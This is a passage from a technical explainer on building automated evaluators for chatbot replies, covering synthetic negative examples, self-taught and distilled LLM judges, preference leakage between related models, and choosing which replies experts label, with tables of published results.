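GLM had the second-best F1, but it gave nearly all its verdicts very high confidence, whether they were right or wrong. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore also discarded many real violations. Iris also used 2 to 14 times less computing power than the other models. But this was the Iris developers' own test, and the best prompted model scored slightly higher than Iris on public benchmarks filtered to fit the developers' policy.

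Whether the saving matters depends on volume. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, the kettle shop would pay 50 cents a day to judge 500 replies, so it has little reason to train an evaluator. A service with 10 million replies a day would pay $10,000 a day. OpenAI has used as much as 16% of a launch's total computing power for safety reasoning, and in some areas it uses small classifiers to select the messages that Safety Reasoner reviews. Lin and colleagues, whose judge calls a large model for every score, plan to train a smaller evaluator from it.

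Both kinds of evaluator still need to be checked against labels. Ovalle and colleagues tell users to set Iris's thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations, because false alarms may be more common there than in the published test. For the coach, a prompted judge is the sensible start. The replies graded along the way can later help train an evaluator if the coach regrades the early ones under the final rubric.

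## Can training examples be built so that their labels are known in advance?

A developer can get some labels without grading anything by deliberately making good replies worse. If a program changes "within seven days" to "within seven years" in a correct reply to the kettle customer, the new reply must be a fail. This label is synthetic because it comes from the edit rather than a person's verdict. It takes almost no work to produce, but it is right only if the edit made the reply worse. The evaluator also learns only about the faults that someone thought to introduce.

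### Replies from other conversations

The simplest method needs no editing. Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, took about 1.4 million messages and replies from Douban, a Chinese forum. They treated each real reply as good and a reply picked at random from elsewhere in the collection as bad, a technique called negative sampling. A neural network scores each reply between 0 and 1, and training lowers this loss:

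$$J = \max\{0,\ \Delta - s(q, r) + s(q, r^-)\}$$

Here $q$ is the message, $r$ is the real reply, $r^-$ is the random one, and $\Delta$ is the margin by which the real reply should outscore the random one. If $\Delta$ is 0.5, the real reply scores 0.7 and the random one scores 0.4, the loss is 0.2. If the random reply scored 0.2 instead, the loss would be zero and the pair would not affect training.

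The full RUBER measure also compares the reply with a reference answer, but the network does not need one. Nine volunteers rated replies from two chatbots. The network's Spearman correlations with their ratings were 0.43 and 0.42, which is very good for a method with no human labels. ROUGE's correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, and the volunteers' average correlations with one another were 0.50 and 0.47.

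But random replies soon become too easy to reject. A reply about football clearly doesn't belong in a conversation about kettles, so the loss reaches zero before the evaluator has learned anything subtle. *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* (2021) points out that evaluators trained this way treat any reply with similar content as good, so they would probably accept the "seven years" reply. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) provided harder examples for more than 11,000 conversations, using irrelevant replies that borrow words from the conversation. However, people had to write these replies, which brought back much of the work that negative sampling was meant to save.

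Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, used a wider range of automatic corruptions to train an evaluator called MAUDE. They made bad replies by shuffling, dropping or repeating words in real ones, and by taking replies from other conversations and from a simple chatbot. They trained MAUDE with a cross-entropy loss, labelling real replies 1 and bad ones 0. The table shows how far MAUDE's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, when another reply replaced the real one.

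| Replacement | Intended label | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| The real reply, translated into another language and back | Good | 0.07 |
| A chatbot's reply to the same conversation | Good | 0.31 |
| A person's reply from another conversation | Bad | 0.29 |
| The real reply with words missing | Bad | 0.30 |
| The real reply with words shuffled | Bad | 0.73 |
| The real reply with words repeated | Bad | 0.87 |

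MAUDE scored a chatbot's replies to a conversation slightly lower than human replies taken from other conversations. So did the three other evaluators that Sinha and colleagues trained with the same loss. The training data seems to have included that chatbot's text only as bad examples, so the evaluators may have learned to recognize machine-written text instead of bad replies. It is also possible that the chatbot's replies were poor.

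MAUDE agreed only weakly with people. Its average correlation with existing human ratings of whole conversations was 0.24 across eight qualities. For avoiding repetition, the correlation was −0.04, even though repeated words had lowered its scores more than anything else. Real chatbots probably repeat questions and ideas over a conversation, not single words within a reply.

### A good answer to a different question

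Modern LLMs can write much more convincing bad replies. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, started with 20,582 reasoning questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used these to train Llama 3 70B as a judge of pairs:

1. Mixtral, another open LLM, answers the user's question normally. This answer is the winner.
2. Mixtral writes an altered question that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" and answers that one well. This answer is the loser.
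3. A judge sees the original question with both answers in random order, and writes out its reasoning and verdict 15 times.
4. A program discards the verdicts that chose the loser and keeps one of the others at random. If none are left, it drops the pair.
5. The researchers fine-tune Llama on the verdicts and reasoning that remain, then repeat the process with the improved judge.

Mixtral also judged the first round, and Llama judged the later ones. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original Llama.

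Suppose the question is "Should I pay off my credit card or put the money into savings?" Mixtral answers, "Pay off the card first if its interest rate is higher, but keep some cash for emergencies." It then changes the question to "Should I pay off my student loan or put the money into a pension?" and answers, "Take any employer contribution first, then compare the loan's interest rate with the return you expect." The second answer is sensible but doesn't help with the credit card question. If the judge picks the credit card answer in 11 of its 15 attempts, the program keeps one of those 11 explanations for training.

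Asking Mixtral for a bad answer directly is simpler but less effective. After one round of training, an evaluator trained on such answers reached 80.7% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% for one trained on answers to altered questions. An LLM asked for a bad answer probably makes the fault too obvious, whereas its answer to an altered question is as fluent as the good answer.

Some of the labels will be wrong, because if the altered question is too close to the original, its answer may be just as good or better. Step 4 does little to catch these errors. A judge that recognizes the better answer 90% of the time would still have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of choosing the intended winner at least once in 15 independent attempts, and the program would then keep that mistaken verdict. The true figure is probably lower, since real attempts tend to repeat one another.

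The method also assumes that the normal answer is good. If Mixtral answered, "I'm sorry, but I can't give financial advice", the method would label that reply the winner, even though the budgeting coach would fail it.

### Higher scores, but little more agreement with people

Five rounds of training raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.4% to 88.3%. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same model on HelpSteer2, a dataset with 10,000 human annotations. The table leaves out one of RewardBench's four categories, ordinary chat, where every version scored at least 94%.

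| Training | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Built pairs, one round | 83.9 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Built pairs, five rounds | 88.3 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, one round | 85.6 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

In the paper's main comparison, the evaluator trained on built pairs scored 88.3% and the one trained on human labels scored 85.6%, but the latter had only one round of training. When each had one round, the evaluator trained on human labels scored higher. When both had repeated rounds, the one trained on built pairs scored 1.3 points higher, entirely because of hard chat. Training on a mix of the two kinds of data was barely better than training on human labels alone.

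The hard chat category suits this method because, according to *RewardBench* (2024), the losing reply in 226 of its 456 pairs answers a similar but different instruction. Llama had therefore been trained on nearly the same kind of pair. That similarity can't explain the 22-point gain in safety, so Llama also learned something more general.

On MT-Bench, agreement with people's choices of the better reply rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. There was little room for improvement, since the human experts in the original study agreed with one another on 81% of votes, excluding ties. On a separate part of HelpSteer2, agreement with human ratings rose more, from 65.5% to 71.0%.

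Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta later found a similar gap in *J1* (2025). They used 17,000 pairs built from altered questions and another 5,000 from mathematics problems, in which the losing answer reached the wrong result. They trained two Llama models on these pairs by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct verdict.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
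|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| JudgeBench (right in both orders) | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

PPE Preference consists of 10,200 choices that people made between chatbot replies. The 70B model gained 0.4 points on this test, which could be chance. People's choices are noisy, and even DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, reached only 68.0%. But the 70B model improved by 7 to 11 points on the other three tests.

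The most likely explanation is that built pairs mainly teach a judge to detect answers that are wrong or miss the question. The small model often missed these faults, so learning to catch them also improved its agreement with people. The large model already caught most of them. When both replies are decent, people choose based on things like tone and level of detail, and pairs built by altering the question don't teach a judge about those.

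A benchmark can also understate an evaluator's value. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a reward model for image captions on automatically labelled pairs. The model scored lower on a standard benchmark than the version it replaced, but using it reduced invented details in captions by 5.1 points.

### From pairs to single scores

J1 also produced a judge that scores one reply at a time. During training, the judge scored each reply in a pair from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, and it earned a reward if the better reply scored higher. The 8B version was right on 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs. The version that compared replies directly was right in both orders on 42.0% of pairs, or 45.4% when Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded it only for getting both orders right. As with other training on preferences, this method doesn't establish what score a reply needs to be acceptable.

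### J-Zero: training without a dataset

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) removes the human-written questions as well. One model, the Challenger, writes tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them. A reward model, the Judge, scores the answers. The Solver learns to get high scores, while the Challenger learns to write tasks on which the Solver does badly. The Judge also trains in each round, using the Bradley-Terry loss on two kinds of pair.

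In a role pair, the Solver and the Challenger both answer a task that the Challenger wrote. The Solver's answer is labelled the winner and the Challenger's the loser, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. In a subtask pair, the Challenger splits the task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the answers. The combined answer is labelled the winner, and the Solver's answer to the unsplit task is labelled the loser.

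These labels rest on an assumption about which method works better, so the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. In the first round, Claude preferred the intended winner in 87.9% of role pairs but only 21.1% of subtask pairs. Since training used equal numbers of each, about 55% of the labels matched Claude's choice, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement on role pairs later fell to about 66%, as the tasks became too hard for either model to answer well. Agreement on subtask pairs passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%.

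Training the Judge still helped overall. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% over ten rounds. The Solver also scored higher than one trained with a fixed Judge, by 1.7 points on tasks with checkable answers or instructions and by 4.4 points on open-ended tasks. The two Solvers scored almost the same for the first three rounds, and the gap appeared at about the time the subtask labels became reliable.

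People checked little of this. Other LLMs scored the open-ended tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024) explains that the losing replies in its chat section are good answers into which a model inserted factual errors, though people did verify them. The Judge also started as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preferences that people had helped to collect. J-Zero therefore shows that a good evaluator can improve without new labels, but not that one can be trained without any.

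### Pairs that differ in one respect

Built examples can also make existing labels more informative. In the toy evaluator described earlier, one fail from the coach lowered the weight for politeness as well as the weight for declining. Now suppose the evaluator compares the failed reply with one that is equally polite but answers the question. With the Bradley-Terry loss, one training step changes the weight of feature $i$ by

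$$\eta\,(1-p)\,(x_i^{c} - x_i^{r})$$

where $x_i^{c}$ and $x_i^{r}$ are the feature's values in the chosen and rejected replies, and $p$ is the evaluator's probability for the correct choice. Both replies are polite, so the difference for politeness is zero and its weight stays at 0.5. The weight for declining falls from 0 to −0.5.

Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, built such pairs automatically. For each labelled reply, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another reply to the same question, intended to get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 compared the two replies in both orders, and the researchers kept a pair only if DeepSeek-R1 confirmed the intended label both times. They then trained a separate version of Qwen3-8B for each of six criteria, using both the single replies and the pairs. The table shows macro-F1,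 which averages the F1 for passes and the F1 for fails.

| Criterion | No training | Single replies | Pairs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds human | 64.0 | 71.0 | 64.7 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 89.4 | 68.3 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 89.6 |
| No invented facts | 88.7 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 99.6 |
| Correct use of tools | 71.6 | 88.8 | 70.4 | 89.9 |
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 97.7 |
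| Average | 74.5 | 87.9 | 75.9 | 90.4 |

Adding pairs helped on every criterion, but most of the improvement came from the labels on single replies. Pairs alone hardly helped, presumably because they don't set a pass mark. Each criterion needed between 396 and 700 labelled replies to begin with, so the method is useful only to a coach who already has a few hundred labels.

The gain of 2.5 points may also be slightly too high. For the criterion of correct answers, the same question could appear in both the training and test sets with different answers. A built reply could then closely resemble a test reply, which would favor the version trained on pairs. Without that criterion, the average gain is still 2.4 points. The pairs also roughly doubled the training data, and Zangooei and colleagues didn't test whether the same number of extra human labels would have helped more.

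### Faults in the construction

An evaluator learns whatever shortcut separates the good examples from the bad ones. The pairs above are supposed to differ only in the criterion, but the two replies in the paper's own example also differ in tone, length and content. They answer a question about how to pickpocket a stranger. The original reply gives instructions, while the constructed one begins with "I cannot and will not" and goes on to offer safety advice. An evaluator trained on such pairs could learn to pass any reply that starts with a refusal. A better set would include some refusals that should fail and some helpful replies that should pass.

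Technical mistakes can also distort constructed examples. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had DeepSeek write wrong answers in Turkish to test several judges. A five-token limit meant for the judges' one-letter verdicts also cut DeepSeek's answers to a few words. One judge, GLM, then chose the right answer only 64% of the time in Turkish, compared with 96% in English. The result held when the sample grew from 50 to 500, and a further experiment seemed to confirm it, but the difference disappeared after Ballı corrected the limit. An evaluator trained on those examples might have learned that short answers are wrong.

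Only reading the answers revealed the fault, so Ballı recommends reading 15–20 examples from each method of generation before calculating anything. A sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including a fault that affects one example in ten, but only an 18% chance of including one that affects one in a hundred. Simple edits are easier to check. In one test, a program that was supposed to change a number in each of 50 sentences left 20 unchanged, and comparing each sentence with its original caught all 20. A developer could check the "seven years" edits the same way.

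Constructed examples, even flawless ones, may not resemble the chatbot's real mistakes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that LLM judges were substantially worse at grading real students' mathematical reasoning than at grading reasoning written by models. Shopify's handmade tests similarly missed many requests that merchants actually made.

Copying models' real mistakes isn't always enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) inserted arithmetic errors into worked solutions. These included nearly all the errors the models made themselves, yet training on them didn't teach the models to correct their own work. This is only indirect evidence about evaluators, because judging another model's reply is a different task.

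### What people still supply

In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) list what still comes from people, including objectives, initial data, tools, safety limits and independent audits. They also warn that models trained together can adapt to one another while their performance on outside measures stalls or declines. J-Zero's developers could tell that their early subtask labels were unreliable only because they consulted a model outside the loop, and that model could have been wrong too.

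For a new product, the coach's most important contribution is to set the standard for which replies pass. The coach can use built examples where the rules are already clear. For instance, an LLM can rewrite an approved reply so that it declines to give advice, which is a fail under the coach's policy. But no LLM can build a correctly labelled version of "Many people clear expensive debt first, but it depends on your situation" until the coach decides whether that reply should pass. After training the evaluator on built examples, the coach should test it on real replies, because built test replies would share the training examples' blind spots.

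## Can a stronger model supply the labels?

The coach could give the rubric to a strong LLM, have it grade thousands of replies, and train a small evaluator on the verdicts. Researchers call this distillation, with the strong LLM as the teacher model and the small evaluator as the student. Self-Taught Evaluators kept a model's verdict only if it matched a label fixed in advance. Distillation uses the teacher's verdict as the label, so it works for any reply, including "Many people clear expensive debt first, but it depends on your situation". However, the process doesn't show whether the teacher's verdicts are right.

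### From teacher to student

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual steps, to which many developers add a filter (step 3):

1. Collect or generate varied questions and replies.
2. The teacher scores each reply and writes its reasons.
3. A program removes doubtful verdicts.
4. The developer fine-tunes a small model on the verdicts that remain.
5. People grade a separate set of replies, and the developer compares the student's verdicts with theirs.

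Having the teacher grade each reply several times and taking the majority vote filters out occasional errors, but not a mistake the teacher makes every time. *SRR-Judge* (2026) mentions a project that trained small reward models on the majority vote of several LLM verdicts. At $0.015 per verdict, grading 10,000 replies three times each would cost $450. The coach would do better to label replies with split votes by hand than to delete them, because they include the borderline cases the student most needs to learn.

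### Why not keep using the teacher?

The main reason for distillation is the price of judging at high volume. LinkedIn's *SAGE*, which judges search results and is unrelated to the *SAGE* that checked facts by web search, used distillation to cut the cost of a judgment by a factor of 92. It can produce more than ten million judgments a day.

A service as small as the kettle shop may never save money by training a student. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) paid about $15 to have GPT-5 grade 7,000 sets of how-to instructions. To train a student, they collected 73,000 GPT-5 verdicts, which would cost about $156 at the same rate. But they also used the student to reward a chatbot during reinforcement learning, which takes a huge number of verdicts.

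Student models can be very fast. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained a judge with 7 billion parameters that compared 5,000 pairs of replies in three minutes on eight graphics processors. The judge gave its scores before its reasons, so it could stop after scoring. Writing out the reasons as well took 50 minutes.

A student can also run on the company's own computers, which keeps customers' conversations private, although any real conversations in the training set still have to go to the teacher. The student's version also stays fixed, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a model at any time. When Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) wanted to run one more experiment for *Preference Leakage*, Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

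Providers may restrict using their models' outputs to train other models, so a developer should read the terms first. An open-weight teacher can avoid the problem if its licence allows distillation.

### JudgeLM and other early students

JudgeLM was one of the first large attempts. Zhu and colleagues gathered 105,000 questions, collected answers from 11 open LLMs, and paid about $4,000 for GPT-4 to score pairs of answers and explain the scores. They set aside 5,000 questions for testing and trained student models of three sizes on different amounts of the remaining data. The table shows how often each student agreed with GPT-4.

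| Student | 3,500 examples | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 75.9% | 78.9% | 81.4% | 83.7% |
| 13 billion | 80.6% | 83.2% | 84.4% | 85.9% |
| 33 billion | 85.4% | 87.5% | 88.8% | 90.1% |

Tripling the data added between one and three points. The size of the student model mattered more, since the largest student did better with 3,500 examples than the smallest did with 100,000.

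The 90% is agreement with GPT-4, but the paper compares it with the agreement between people on MT-Bench, which is at most 82%. On PandaLM's test set, which has human labels, the largest student agreed with people 75.2% of the time. Huang and colleagues later measured 75.8% for GPT-4, its teacher, on the same test, which would make the two about equal. Zhu and colleagues give 66.5% for GPT-4, which would put the student well ahead, but they copied that figure from the PandaLM paper.

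*Prometheus* (2023), the rubric-reading judge that Huang and colleagues found as narrow as JudgeLM, had an open successor in 2024, Prometheus 2.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evaluation Models from Large Language Models for Sequence Generation*, showed that the student could be far smaller. Their method, known first as ECT (evaluation capability transfer) and later as CSEM, had ChatGPT give 15,000 texts between one and five stars. They then trained models with 125 million and 355 million parameters to predict the stars. On news summaries that people had rated, the results depended on whether the evaluator saw a reference summary:

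| Evaluator | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (teacher) | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| Student, 125 million | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Student, 355 million | 0.442 | 0.389 |

The figures are average Spearman correlations with the human ratings. Both students did better than ChatGPT when they had a reference and worse when they didn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that a student can outperform ChatGPT partly because it predicts fractions of a star, which separates summaries that ChatGPT scored the same. Adding a second teacher lowered the best correlation from 0.442 to 0.397, perhaps because the two teachers used the star scale differently. When the numbers of labels were similar, human labels produced a better evaluator than labels from ChatGPT.

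### A teacher with the answer key

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained a small evaluator, with 210 million parameters, on about a million labels from Nemotron-Super-v1.5, an open LLM from Nvidia. Nemotron marked answers from 36 models as correct or incorrect. The questions each had one correct answer, such as multiple-choice and mathematics problems. Eleven people checked a sample of the labels, making 3,212 annotations, and agreed with Nemotron 97.5% of the time.

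The teacher was given the correct answer when it reached that 97.5%. It only had to decide whether, say, "2.00" and "2$" meant the same thing. The student's task was similar, and its accuracy, measured against Nemotron's labels, was 97.7% on multiple-choice questions and 93.9% on mathematics. A version trained without the question, on only the answer and the reference, scored 97.3% and 93.9%. An evaluator that works almost as well without the question is matching answers rather than judging replies. We shouldn't expect 97.5% from a teacher that grades the coach's replies without a reference.

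Chang and colleagues' task is closer to what a chatbot does. The judge reads a set of instructions, such as how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment, and decides whether any fault would stop the reader from reaching the goal. It also sees one correct procedure, but other procedures can be just as good. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three annotators on 83.0% of 200 examples, while each annotator agreed with the other two on roughly 85–88%. Without any reference, a teacher would probably do worse on questions it can't answer itself, as the judges did in Krumdick and colleagues' finance test.

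### Mistakes that teacher and student share

Chang and colleagues' student model, How2Judge, agreed with GPT-5 on 90.5% of the same 200 examples and with people on 80.5%. Because every verdict is either "failure" or "no failure", we can calculate from the agreement rates how often both models were right, only one was, or neither was. In the table, "right" means matching the majority of the annotators.

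| | GPT-5 right | GPT-5 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right | 154 | 7 | 161 |
| Student wrong | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

A developer who compared the student only with GPT-5 would find 19 disagreements and think the student was wrong 19 times. It was actually wrong 39 times. GPT-5 made 27 of the same mistakes, so the comparison misses them, and the student was right in 7 of the 19 disagreements.

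Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues offer a correction. If the student agrees with the teacher at rate $A_S$ and the teacher agrees with people at rate $\rho$, the student's estimated agreement with people is

$$A_H = A_S\,\rho + (1 - A_S)(1 - \rho)$$

For How2Judge, the formula gives 0.905 × 0.83 + 0.095 × 0.17 = 0.767, below the true 0.805. The formula assumes that the student copies the teacher as often when the teacher is wrong as when it is right. How2Judge copied 93% of GPT-5's correct verdicts but only 79% of its mistakes, so some of those mistakes were probably random, with no pattern to learn. Systematic mistakes are easier to copy. If the coach's teacher passed every polite refusal to give advice, the student would quickly learn to do the same, and the formula could be too optimistic. The formula also requires $\rho$, which only human labels can provide.

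A student model can match or slightly beat its teacher, perhaps because the teacher's random errors cancel out in training. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026), a student with 150 million parameters agreed with people's average rating of how private a text was slightly more closely than its teacher did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.737 versus 0.716). The test covered only 250 texts, so the difference may be due to chance.

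A student model tends to inherit its teacher's preference for replies that are long or in a certain position. A developer who knows about a bias can sometimes remove it through training. Zhu and colleagues added copies of their training pairs with the two answers swapped and GPT-4's scores swapped to match. With this and two other changes to the training data, the largest JudgeLM model gave the same verdict in both orders 91.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4.

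### Rare failures

Distillation can fail badly when the teacher passes almost everything. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026) describes a system for writing exam questions and an LLM evaluator that checks them. The developers distilled the evaluator into a 14-billion-parameter model and tested this student on 3,593 of the evaluator's verdicts, of which 6.7% were fails. A student that passed every question would have agreed with the teacher 93.3% of the time.

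Repeating the failed questions four times in the training data raised the share of failures that the student caught to 22.1%, and training it on the teacher's full reasoning raised that share to 63.1%. But only 15.2% of the questions it then flagged were ones the teacher had failed, so about 850 of its roughly 1,000 flags were false alarms.

The labels may be part of the problem. When the teacher graded the same questions again, its verdicts changed on 2.6–6.6% of them. The failure rate was only 6.7%, so many of the fails could have been passes on a second grading. A larger student might do better, but the developers didn't test one. The coach should at least have the teacher grade each failed reply again before training on it.

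### Judging a relative

A developer may use the same strong model to write a chatbot's training data and to grade its replies. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues tested whether this makes the grades too generous. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on each set of answers. They compared the copies in pairs, using the two models that had written each pair's training data as judges.

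For each copy, the researchers compared its win rate under its own teacher, $W_{\text{own}}$, with the average $\bar{W}$ of its win rates under both judges:

$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}}$$

The bias score is the mean of this for the two copies. If each copy wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the score is 20%. The table shows the scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini copies under judges with different relations to the model that wrote the data.

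| Relation of the judge to the data's author | Bias score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The author learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The author learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias varied widely between pairs of models, from about zero for GPT-4o and Llama to 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and all the large scores involved Gemini. No people graded these replies, so the scores measure how much each judge favored its own student, not which judge was right. Li and colleagues tested only prompted judges, but a small evaluator distilled from one of them would probably learn the same bias.

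Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges couldn't recognize their own students' replies, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the replies to remove their style.

Other remedies had mixed results. On comparisons with human labels, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly chose a reply from one of its students more often than it wrongly rejected one, by 17.8 points. Warning the judge in its prompt and rewriting the replies both slightly widened this gap, while step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it most, to 7.3. Changing the chatbot's training also helped. The bias score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teacher only chose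 between existing training answers instead of writing them.

Using unrelated models is simpler. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) graded a student's summaries with three judge models, each from a different company and unrelated to the student or its teacher. The judges compared each summary only with the original article. Comparing it with the teacher's summary would have rewarded imitation.

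Unrelated judges can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers. It is also hard to be sure two models are unrelated, since many are trained on other models' text. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between models may reflect this overlap in training.

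### Explanations from the teacher, ratings from people

A teacher model can write assessments while people supply the ratings. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges*, Ghari, Peters and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, assess each text on several criteria. They trained one part of the student model to write such assessments and another part to predict people's ratings from them. They then rewarded the first part whenever its text raised the predicted probability of the true human rating. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings. Both trained evaluators use a model with 9 billion parameters.

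| Evaluator | Accuracy of summaries | Success of attempts to get harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (teacher) | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Trained to predict ratings directly | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Trained with explanations and ratings | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The explanations made a large difference for summaries and a small one for harmful replies. But the method needs existing human ratings, so it can't help the coach at the start.

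LinkedIn instead used people's time to correct the teacher before distilling it. Experts on the product team labelled a few hundred search results and worked through their disagreements with the teacher, much as Honeycomb did. Kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.77 over four rounds. The first round's gain, to 0.71, came from correcting the experts' labels, because the teacher's labels reflected details in long job postings and profiles that the experts had missed.

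## How far can a few hundred human labels go?

LinkedIn used a few hundred expert labels to correct a teacher model, but that many labels can also train an evaluator directly. Developers can get more out of each label by choosing carefully which replies people grade. They can also reduce what the evaluator has to learn, usually by keeping a large model fixed and training only a small part on the labels.

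### Choosing what to label

Active learning, which Zhen and colleagues used to revise a judge's prompt, can also pick the examples for training an evaluator. *DALL* (2026) lists the usual reasons for picking an example: the model's prediction for it is uncertain, several models give it different predictions, or it resembles many other examples, so its label is informative about them too.

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google does this for ads that break its policies. The process needs no labels at the start:

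1. An LLM labels a large set of ads, using a prompt such as "Is this ad clickbait?"
2. A program groups similar ads into clusters, separately for the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled harmless.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the program finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the program favors pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
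5. Some of the experts' labels fine-tune the model, and the rest test it.
6. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or stops improving.

Expert review is useful when an LLM gives two similar ads opposite labels, because either the LLM has mislabelled one or the ads fall on opposite sides of the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The budgeting coach could look for the same kind of pair among chatbot replies. If a draft judge passed "Many people clear expensive debt first, but it depends on your situation" and failed a slightly reworded version, the coach's verdicts on both would show what to correct.

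Krause and Chang fine-tuned two small Google models on two tasks. They compared training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with training on 250 to 450 from experts. The table shows each model's kappa with the experts.

| Task | Model size | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Simpler | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
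| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved a lot with far fewer labels, while the smaller one gained almost nothing. Neither came close to the experts.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the choice of ads, because the experts' labels were also better and the mix of examples changed. The crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one, so a model that copied the crowd perfectly would have done no better than that. About 40% of the experts' ads were violations, compared with 5% of the crowd's. Krause and Chang didn't test having experts label a few hundred random ads. The test ads also came from the selection process, so the results apply to borderline cases and may favor a model trained on similar ones.

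Selection saves a lot of reading when failures are rare. About 160 of the 400 training ads for the simpler task were violations. If 1% of ordinary ads are violations, experts would have to read about 16,000 random ads to find that many. But the experts also labelled test ads, which brought the totals to about 650 ads for the simpler task and 400 for the harder one, and at least two experts rated each ad.

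Chatbot replies may be harder to judge than ads because the verdict also depends on the conversation. The method, like choosing replies by the judge's uncertainty, can miss mistakes that the draft judge makes every time, so people should also label some random replies.

### Ignorance and disagreement

A judge can be unsure about a reply for two reasons. The experts may disagree about it, in which case more labels will only confirm the split. Or the judge may not know what the experts think, in which case more labels will help. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to tell these apart. The judge predicts what share of experts would give each verdict, $\hat{q}$. The method treats this prediction as if it were worth $\lambda$ labels and adds the real labels, $c$:

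$$\alpha = \lambda \hat{q} + c$$

Suppose the judge predicts that 80% of experts would pass a reply, and $\lambda$ is 5. The prediction counts as four passes and one fail. If three experts fail the reply, the total becomes four passes and four fails, so the estimate drops to 50%. Another reply with 50 passes and 50 fails has the same estimate, but one more label would hardly change it. A developer who picks the replies with estimates closest to 50% will treat the two alike.

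The total uncertainty about the next label is the sum of the two kinds:

$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y; p)$$

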